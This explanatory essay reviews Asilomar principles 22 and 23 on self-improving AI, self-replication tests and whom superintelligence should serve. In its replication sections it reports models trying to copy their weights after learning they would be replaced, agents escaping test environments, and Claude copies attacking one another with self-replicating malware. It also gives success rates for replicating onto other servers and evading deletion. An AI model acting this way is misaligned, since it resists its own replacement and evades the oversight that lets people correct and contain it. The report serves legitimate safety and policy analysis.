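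The filing gives some support to the charge that Anthropic tells two audiences different things. Mowshowitz, who is often sympathetic to the company, concluded that its core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also thought it played down the danger for investors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Aguirre went beyond the evidence when he wrote that "most experts" expect people to lose control of self-improving AI, since the statement cites no survey.

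Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for customers can make AI more dangerous, but objects to the argument coming from Anthropic, which is winning that competition. He also asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. A slowdown that starts when Anthropic is ahead might keep it ahead. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker in June that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because some company would always refuse. At that point, Anthropic had suggested arms-control treaties on medium-range missiles as a loose model but had not explained how an agreement on AI would work.

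Anthropic's most complete answer is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though it does not address these critics by name. Amodei considers a full stop impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes that AI can be safe if its makers choose well, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", since rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers, but he admits that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

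Some evidence supports his theory. Rivals published safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, and OpenAI announced its own resident evaluators a month after Anthropic's. But rivals can also copy a retreat, and Anthropic's decision in February made it easier for any company to treat pausing alone as foolish. The reply also does not explain why Anthropic needs to be among the leaders in self-improvement rather than selling good models.

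Amodei has moved towards his critics on legislation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a draft law that the company had circulated in Congress by October. The draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, let the government block a model only if it proved an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and overrode some state laws. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that by 30 November Amodei wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. He also wanted the law to block the training or release of models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. This would restore roughly what Anthropic promised for itself in 2023 and extend it to every company. He argued that states should be free to set stricter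 rules in most areas.

### Who checks from outside?

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove confidential details. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material, as they did in its assessment of acceleration.

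*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes similar agreements between OpenAI and METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope that OpenAI has agreed to, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Having four assessors reduces the danger that one becomes too friendly with the company. But a problem outside their fixed scopes may not be any assessor's responsibility.

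Both schemes are weaker than the comparison with banks suggests. A bank examiner works for the state, which can order a bank to raise capital or stop a line of business. METR can only report what it finds, and it has access because the companies agreed to give it. This is still a large improvement on 2025, when outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release and saw little of the research behind them.

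Evaluators would be more useful if they had agreed quantities to verify. Anthropic proposed three in September: how much AI research is led by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last would show whether safety research gets as much attention as the company claims. During METR's visit in the autumn, Anthropic cancelled the check on how it divides its computing power.

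### Does the law reach models that never leave the company?

Most AI laws apply when a company releases a model, but a self-improving system does its work before any release. A company could keep its best research model to itself for a year and sell only weaker ones.

California's SB 53 is the US law that comes closest to covering this case, because it also applies to risks from internal use. But by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the law's threshold of 10^26 training calculations. Unless Anthropic's research models are much larger than its products, some of the AI speeding up its research may fall outside the law.

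SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own framework, which gives the thresholds some legal force. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

The federal government has focused on the release of AI models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that invites companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That period never begins if a company doesn't intend to release a model. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government can therefore act forcefully, but no federal statute sets safety conditions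 for using AI to do AI research.

The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies place on the market and exempts research and testing before then. The EU's code of practice asks companies to assess risks during development, but only for models that they will eventually sell. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escapes from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts those tests outside the Commission's authority. If the Commission goes ahead, its decision may settle whether EU law covers a model's behaviour before it goes on sale.

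### Conitzer's argument

Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people don't know what safe self-improvement would require. Most of these measures assume this knowledge. At an October 2026 meeting of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, he joined a working group asked to list concrete conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with self-improvement. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security flaws in computer networks to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

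Conitzer thinks the list was so varied because the members were imagining different outcomes. He distinguishes three levels, apart from the possibility that the process simply stalls:

- AI becomes much better at what it does now, such as hacking and proving theorems, but acts mainly through computers.
- AI also acts widely in the physical world, running factories and building robots, and people can still follow its reasoning.
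- AI understands the world in terms that people can't grasp, so they can no longer give it useful guidance.

Better network security would help a great deal at the lowest level but hardly at all at the highest. Conitzer compares people at the highest level to a dog whose owner asks it whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view on dinner but can't understand that question. He knows of no good argument for which level to expect, and he wants this to be clearer before anyone starts.

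He thinks requiring human approval at each step would not solve the problem. He notes that experienced judges may already be reluctant to overrule a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk. A laboratory manager would find it far harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues for building an even more capable one. This concern applies directly to the frameworks, which all end with a person deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

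He then asks why two developers might pursue self-improvement even if both thought it dangerous. In his simplest game, a developer that goes ahead gains 1, and each project causes expected harm of *r* to both developers. If only one goes ahead, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If both do and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2*r*. Whatever the other does, going ahead changes a developer's own result by 1 − *r*, so each will go ahead if *r* is below 1. But if *r* is also above 1/2, both end up worse off than if neither had.

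The risks from separate projects might not be cumulative. If self-improving AI is either always fatal or always harmless, a second project adds no danger, and each developer gets 1 − *r* when both proceed. Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour is lighting candles anyway, the other is no safer sitting in the dark.

| Harm from one project, *r* | Risks add up | A second project adds no risk |
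|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both go ahead, and both gain | Both go ahead, and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both go ahead, and both lose (a Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both go ahead, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither goes ahead | Either both go ahead or neither does |

Conitzer suspects the real situation is somewhere between the two columns. For *r* = 1.5, the bad outcome in which both proceed remains stable as long as the second project adds less than two thirds of the first one's risk.

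The remedy depends on the case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise by one developer doesn't change what is best for the other, so somebody has to impose a penalty. With *r* = 3/4, a penalty larger than a quarter of the benefit would be enough. In the flammable house, each neighbour would rather stop if confident that the other had stopped, so trustworthy inspection might be enough without any penalty. In that case, resident evaluators at both OpenAI and Anthropic would be much more useful than evaluators at only one.

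The game also helps in judging Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise, which was the fear that pausing alone would make the world less safe. A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage but removes half the danger if risks add up, and removes none if they don't. Its pause would make the world less safe only if the remaining projects were more dangerous than its own or became more reckless in its absence. That could be true, but Conitzer's game can't support it because it treats the two developers as identical. Real developers also disagree about *r*, and one that believes it is 1/4 will continue even when the other is terrified.

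### Could AI do the safety research?

Many people at AI companies hope that faster AI research will include faster safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) gives the best evidence for this. AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten of the measurable faults they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

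Each fault was "well-characterized," as the title puts it, meaning that somebody had already identified it and found a way to score it. The agents could therefore try many methods and keep what worked. A company preparing for self-improving AI has to worry most about faults that nobody has identified. Conitzer observes that in the past two years leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure that, as far as he knows, nobody clearly anticipated.

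Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score 60% or more on so few pairs about one time in thirty, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported that two other models scored close to chance. Experts disagree about what makes research good, so a low score may partly reflect unusual taste, but a company would have little reason to let AI direct its safety work based on these results.

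*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about using AI for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. One difficulty is that timing a program shows whether an attempt to speed it up has failed, but a mistaken argument that a model is safe may look exactly like a correct one. If the same kind of model writes and reviews the argument, the reviewer may make the same mistake as the writer, and adding more automated researchers would not help.

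Conitzer calls fully automating alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all later alignment research, building that AI is the last alignment research they do, and everything depends on having done it well. He accepts that such a system would be better than nothing if self-improvement were going to happen anyway. He also found that the idea's keenest supporters did not feel at all ready.

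Partly automating safety research could still do a lot of good, depending on how much AI also speeds up capability research. If AI makes safety research twice as fast and capability research three times as fast, safety falls further behind. Anthropic's waiting period at least favours safety, because it applies only to work on capabilities. A new model could spend its first 14 days on safety research, and the company's human researchers would then have to work out which of its results to believe.

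## Can AI systems copy themselves, and what limits apply?

Principle 22 also covers AI systems designed to self-replicate in a way that could rapidly increase their "quantity". Copying is a different danger from improvement, because a copy is no smarter than the original. A thousand copies may all miss an error in a proof that one copy cannot find, but they can do about a thousand times as much routine work and are much harder to shut down than one.

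Suppose 10,000 copies of a system are running on other people's computers and their number doubles every three days. If defenders delete 99% of them in one afternoon, the remaining 100 will grow back to 10,000 in about 20 days. A company can stop a self-improving model that exists only in its own data centre by switching off the machines, as long as somebody notices the danger in time.

### Copies that people run on purpose

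AI companies constantly copy their models, running one model on many chips at once to serve all their customers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in science from single AI systems to groups of agents. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic gave three copies of Claude competing objectives in a shared programming job, and that they attacked one another with self-replicating malware. Only the malware copied itself. Anthropic had started all three copies of Claude and could stop them.

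The more serious worry is copies on computers whose owners never agreed to run them. A criminal could launch a model that spreads this way, or a model could copy itself without being instructed to. Either way, nobody would have a list of where the copies were.

A model's size limits where it could run undetected. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the numbers set by training), according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Models of that size need a data centre, where their developers can watch them. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may have only a few billion and can run on much cheaper machines. For now, the most capable models can therefore copy themselves to the fewest places.

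### Why the stages don't add up

To spread without permission, an AI system has to obtain computing resources, obtain the model's weights (another name for its parameters), start a working copy, and keep that copy running when people try to remove it. If it fails at any stage, there is no lasting copy. With an 80% chance of success at each stage, and if the stages are independent, the overall chance is

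0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

A system that looks good at everything would therefore fail more often than it succeeded. The chance of three successful copies in a row, each made by the one before, would be 7%.

Real stages are not independent. The overall rate could be as high as 80% if attempts that succeed at one stage tend to succeed at the others, or below 41% if a careless early step causes trouble later. Finding the actual rate requires testing the whole sequence.

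Even a system that rarely succeeds in copying itself can still spread, because it can keep trying. Growth depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. If each copy makes 20 attempts and 6% succeed, it produces 1.2 new copies on average, so the population grows. If defenders remove each copy after ten attempts, the average falls to 0.6 and the population dies out. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without blocking every attempt, provided they find copies quickly.

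### From Fudan to RepliBench

The first prominent claim of AI self-replication came in December 2024, when Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They reported that a system based on Meta's Llama 3.1 had copied itself in 5 of 10 trials and one based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 9 of 10. They cited the Asilomar AI Principles as a warning that the ability to replicate and improve itself is enough for AI to outsmart humanity. Principle 22 calls only for strict controls and does not make that claim.

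The set-up made the task much easier than escaping would be. The researchers told each system to replicate itself on the same machine, which had ample computing power, and started it in a folder containing its own files. The system did not have to obtain resources or gain access to protected weights, and nobody tried to remove the copy in these trials. A commentary, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, pointed out that the result did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication, though it accepted that the systems could copy themselves and adapt to errors. The systems also made some basic mistakes, and in one failed trial a system shut down its own model while trying to make room for the copy.

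The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tested the stages separately, so its scores do not show how often a model would complete the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups. But the scoring allowed ten attempts at each task and required only one success. A model with a 7% chance on each attempt would pass more than half the time. If it had to get through four such stages in a single attempt, it would succeed about once in 42,000 tries.

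In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But two months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not combine, over long periods and in real settings, the abilities needed to escape control.

### The tests of 2026

In May, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, instructed AI agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there. Their published success rates leave out runs in which the agent refused. That is the right way to measure ability, but refusal is also a safeguard, so the table gives the rates with and without those runs.

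| Model | Released | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The models in the table installed copies of an open-weight Qwen model rather than of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' computers. The 81% measures skill at setting up a model on somebody else's machine. An agent trying to escape from Anthropic would first have to get past the company's protection against theft of its models' weights.

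The Qwen models copied themselves. A small one, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. A larger one succeeded in 19% on the first server, and its copies then succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second server and 6% on a third. At those rates, a chain of three with no retries would succeed about once in a thousand starts. But the small model completed such a chain, from Canada to the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and did not intervene after that.

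Each test server had a single easy flaw and no defences. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many such test environments to "soft jelly" but still thinks the research is valuable. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reported that an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, reached an average of 61.8% of an isolated, deliberately vulnerable test network within a week.

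Anthropic turned to small models and cheap household devices in October. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe two experiments that are easy to confuse. In one, they split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

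The other experiment used eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. This is roughly what we would expect if the chances of success at each stage multiply. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

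Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the testers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman accept that the open devices make the result an upper bound, and wrote that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The experiment shows that copying no longer depends on a frontier model, which is important, but Kurtzer is right that it does not show a small model spreading through real homes. Anthropic competes with the makers of free models, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the experiment.

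Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflict. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published principle 22, so he had no obvious reason to play down the danger. But the review covers only models available up to mid-2025 and does not include the large gains in Palisade's table. It also notes that the most realistic test would be to release a replicator onto the internet. No responsible researcher would do that, so this problem may remain even if research improves.

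### Would a system copy itself without orders?

Most of these tests measured whether a system can copy itself when told to. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models tried to copy themselves. In one, more than half of the models tested tried when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational pressure. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

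The results depend on what counts as spontaneous copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service available while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down. Starting more copies is a sensible way to do this, and a human engineer might do the same. Copying becomes alarming if the agent ignores a resource limit or hides the copies. Counting every copy as an escape would overstate the danger, but counting only copies made for no reason would probably miss it.

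### Which rules name self-replication?

Two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have downgraded self-replication in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards, as Air and colleagues report. In 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release. Anthropic made its latest change in February 2026, the month it released Opus 4.6, which later scored five times as high as its predecessor on Palisade's test.

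These decisions have a reasonable defence, though it doesn't apply to open-weight models. A company's model can't copy itself elsewhere without its weights, which the company already has to protect from theft. The ability to replicate also does little harm if the system has no other dangerous abilities. But the defence depends on containment, and several companies' agents escaped their test environments in 2026.

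The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions models making copies of themselves as a possible systemic risk, and the EU's code of practice lists the ability to self-replicate as a source of risk that companies should consider. Loss of control is also one of the four risks the code requires companies to assess, as Uuk and colleagues note, so a bad test result could delay a release. The code sets no specific limit on self-replication.

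California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not mention self-replication. They cover a model that escapes its developer's control only if the result could meet their definition of a catastrophe. Qwen3.6-27B almost certainly falls below even the European training-compute threshold, so the rules mostly do not cover the models best able to spread unnoticed.

Ordinary criminal law covers part of the gap. An American jury convicted Robert Morris in 1990 for releasing one of the first internet worms, and someone who launched an AI worm today could face similar charges. But such laws punish people after the damage is done, and they help little if nobody knows who started the first copy or if a model started it without orders.

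*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes requiring every AI agent to register each new agent as it creates it. The organisation using the agents would set its replication policy in advance, since people could not approve each copy in time. It could be liable for unregistered copies, and registered agents might have to report any they encountered. This would help a company keep track of its own agents, but criminals would not register theirs, and a household television has no way to check whether the program running on it is registered.

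Current controls go beyond testing, but most serve purposes other than preventing self-copying. Companies guard weights against theft and train models to refuse requests to hack. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of Palisade's runs, though anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train it not to refuse. Scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 called for a firm line against unapproved replication, but neither Europe nor the United States has a binding rule that sets one. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to attack and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

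### Should one principle cover both dangers?

Self-improvement and self-replication both compound, and each can help the other, because more copies can do more research and better models are better at spreading. The two can also happen together. Nolan reports that when Anthropic's small models left notes for later copies of themselves, success at setting up a copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones, even though the weights had not changed.

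Treating self-improvement and self-copying together gives poor guidance about who should do what. Only a few companies with large data centres can pursue rapid self-improvement, so strict controls on their laboratories could cover most of that danger. The models that spread may be small ones that anybody can download, and those best placed to stop them include device makers, network operators and the police.

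The word "designed" is a further weakness, because nobody designed Qwen to self-replicate. Palisade's researchers told it to in a single instruction. Copying a model takes ordinary skills in programming and running computers, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) observes that an AI system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself. A separate principle on replication would have to apply to whoever runs a model as well as whoever designed it, and require them to be able to find and stop every copy.

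## What would it mean for superintelligence to serve the common good?

A company that could stop every unwanted copy of a superintelligence and control the original would still have to decide whom the superintelligence should serve. The answer in Principle 23, Common Good, comes almost word for word from chapter 14 of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which any superintelligence should be built to benefit all of humanity and should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The Asilomar text puts these two conditions in the opposite order and adds that the benefit must not go to just "one state or organization". This addition also resembles one of Bostrom's footnotes, in which he contrasts the good of everyone with the good of whoever builds superintelligence first.

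The same footnote settles several points that the Asilomar text leaves open. Bostrom meant the principle to protect animals and any conscious machines as well as people. He did not want a developer to substitute its own moral intuitions for those of the wider community, and he did not mean to rule out private ownership of AI.

Bostrom gave reasons of fairness and prudence for sharing the gains. Anyone who builds a superintelligence puts everybody in danger, including people who never agreed to it, so everybody should get a share. Sharing would also make a race less dangerous, because countries that expect to benefit whoever wins have less reason to rush or fight. A winner could also afford to be generous. Bostrom thought most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He admitted that this fails for people who care about being richer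 than everyone else, and for anyone who could use extra wealth to buy a longer life.

He wanted people to adopt the principle early, while nobody knew who would win. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who studies moral judgement, defended principle 23 on the same grounds in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017). He borrowed the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a fair rule is one you would choose without knowing who you were going to be. Most people in 2017 readily agreed that humanity's most powerful creation should serve everybody, but Greene expected whoever got the power to feel differently. A reader quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, expected the same change and concluded that the leader would not share. Greene hoped that establishing the norm early would make it harder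 for the leader to refuse to share.

### Two tests and the word "only"

A project can pass one of the principle's tests and fail the other. Suppose a company used superintelligence to give every family in the world a good income, but also to suppress every religion except its founder's. Everyone might be richer, but the company would not be serving widely shared ideals. Another company might build an honest and gentle system but fail to benefit all of humanity because it let only one country's citizens use it.

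The word "only" means that a project has to pass both tests. If nobody can identify ideals that are widely shared enough, or find a way to benefit everyone, the principle implies that nobody should build superintelligence yet. The 2017 text does not state this explicitly, and a signer could easily have missed it, whereas the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence openly called for a prohibition until certain conditions were met.

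Both tests concern a project's purpose rather than its outcome, so a developer who sincerely wanted to help everyone but accidentally killed them would pass. The principle also sets no minimum share of the benefits for each person. If superintelligence raised most people's incomes by 1% and its owners' incomes a thousandfold, everyone would benefit, but the owners might become rich enough to rule everyone else.

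### Whose ideals, and who agreed to them?

In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider said that the more content people put into a set of values, the less likely everyone is to share them. Nearly everyone accepts a rule against harming people, for example, but harm is sometimes justified or unavoidable. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on welfare, may accept sacrificing one person to save many. Followers of Immanuel Kant would not, at least without that person's consent. A superintelligence couldn't use a rule that both groups accept to decide what to do when they disagree.

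Widely shared ideals can also be wrong. In 1700 most societies tolerated slavery, and a superintelligence that served the common opinion of the time might have returned runaway slaves to their owners. Bostrom thought one way to avoid this was to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as better thinking, and ordinary people would have no way to check the AI's conclusions.

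A further objection is that AI experts had no special authority to speak for humanity. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that meetings like Asilomar let the people who develop a technology define the public good, and leave the public to accept their judgement. They recall that participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000, including many organisers of the original genetics conferences, agreed that the model no longer suited the times, partly because commerce had given scientists conflicts of interest. The future leaders of AI companies who came to Asilomar in 2017 would have much larger conflicts. The objection applies more to principle 23 than to the other long-term principles, because an AI researcher may know better than most people how a self-improving system could fail, but not what ideals people share.

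Building superintelligence without people's permission might wrong them even if everybody benefited, just as a surgeon who operates on a stranger without permission does wrong even if the operation succeeds. But asking everyone could cause long delays. Bostrom gave an example in which 1% of people die each year and superintelligence carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. If waiting a year would reduce that risk by one percentage point, the lives saved would roughly balance those lost to ordinary causes during the wait. But most people are much less than 1% likely to die in the next year, so a majority would vote to wait. Bostrom imagined such votes recurring every year, so that superintelligence never arrived even though everybody wanted it eventually.

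The votes could not go on for ever if people considered nothing else, because waiting can remove at most 20 percentage points of risk. If a typical voter has a 0.2% chance of dying each year, waiting will stop being worthwhile for that voter after roughly a century. That would still be a terrible delay for people with diseases that a superintelligence could cure, and they would be in the minority at every vote.

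### Hibbard's demand for transparency

Hibbard refused to sign the principles because they did not require developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. Two of the principles call for explanations, but only when AI causes harm or takes part in judicial decisions. Without a broader requirement, he wrote, the public has to trust technology elites to follow the principles and to interpret the ambiguous ones reasonably, and history has many examples of such trust being misplaced.

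He warned that companies could claim to share prosperity while paying people who had lost their jobs barely enough to live on and keeping enormous wealth for themselves. Their owners could then buy enhancements for their own brains, so inequality in wealth would lead to inequality in intelligence. He also expected people to grow up with talking AI companions that advertisers paid for. The companion might be kind, useful and free, and its user might never learn that it was nudging them towards a product or political party.

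The usual objection to publishing how advanced AI works is that it would help people who want to misuse it. Hibbard answered that respectable companies hide wrongdoing too, as Volkswagen did with software that cheated emissions tests. He also thought that secret algorithms gave a developer a lead of only a year or so, since data mattered more. The second argument is less convincing now, because Anthropic's Jared Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress, and publishing them could help a careless rival a great deal.

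Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about a system's goals and safety measures was probably good, but that openness about source code and research could make the race to develop AI closer and leave the leaders less time for safety. Hibbard's "purpose" falls mostly under the first kind of openness, while his "means" includes much of the second.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, which partly meets the demand for openness about purpose. But a company's public statements can be false, as Volkswagen's were when it said its cars were clean, so somebody has to inspect the systems themselves. Inspectors who don't profit from the product can do this inside a company without publishing its methods, though the public then has to trust them.

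### OpenAI's duty to humanity

A company can try to make a promise to humanity binding by writing it into its own rules. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its early filings described a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put another's interests before one's own.

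The charter also makes an unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project with good values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This would end a race in the way Bostrom hoped, but OpenAI decides whether a rival's values are good enough and whether its chances are better than even, and as of December 2026 it had not stopped competing with any rival.

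Humanity can't sue to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose, but Tech Policy Press explained before the company's 2025 restructuring that the attorneys general of Delaware and California could take the nonprofit to court if it did not manage the business for that purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposed the restructuring, arguing that the founders had chosen the nonprofit form so that the law would make them favour the public over investors.

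The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, with conditions the attorneys general had negotiated. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the company and held shares in it worth about $130 billion. The foundation planned to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got a 27% stake and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI. OpenAI has therefore guaranteed one company access to the technology it promised to develop for everyone, although Microsoft could sell that technology widely.

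The foundation's control is also less independent than it sounds. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment, says that only two of the foundation's eleven directors are not also directors of the company. The second, safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline California had set. When the foundation considers whether to overrule the company, the other nine have to review decisions they made as company directors.

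EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. That ratio is an unfair measure because the foundation had received the shares only two months earlier. A better test in a few years will be whether it gives away 5% a year, as American law normally requires of private foundations, which would be more than $8 billion.

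OpenAI has also changed its language. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles that Sam Altman published in April, and Index.vn notes that they make fewer promises about OpenAI's own conduct and more suggestions for governments and the rest of the industry. When the company filed to go public in June, Altman argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). His position is close to principle 23, but it doesn't bind OpenAI. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim noted in Fortune that the missions of both the foundation and the company leave out safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

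### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Anthropic has acknowledged that being a public benefit corporation makes its directors accountable only to shareholders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares. A farmer in Kenya who lost her land to an AI-run fraud could not sue over how the directors had weighed her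 interests.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make up for this. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect four of its seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the founders have 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the share sale and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters, so they cannot use their shares to make the board put profit first. They do have influence as suppliers of computing power, although Zinner found no evidence in the contracts that any supplier had used it to apply pressure.

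But the trustees choose their own successors. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic sold its shares, so four people whom the public did not choose can select most of the board of a company that may build superintelligence. By Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The trust may well make better decisions than investors would, but it is a poor way to find out what humanity wants.

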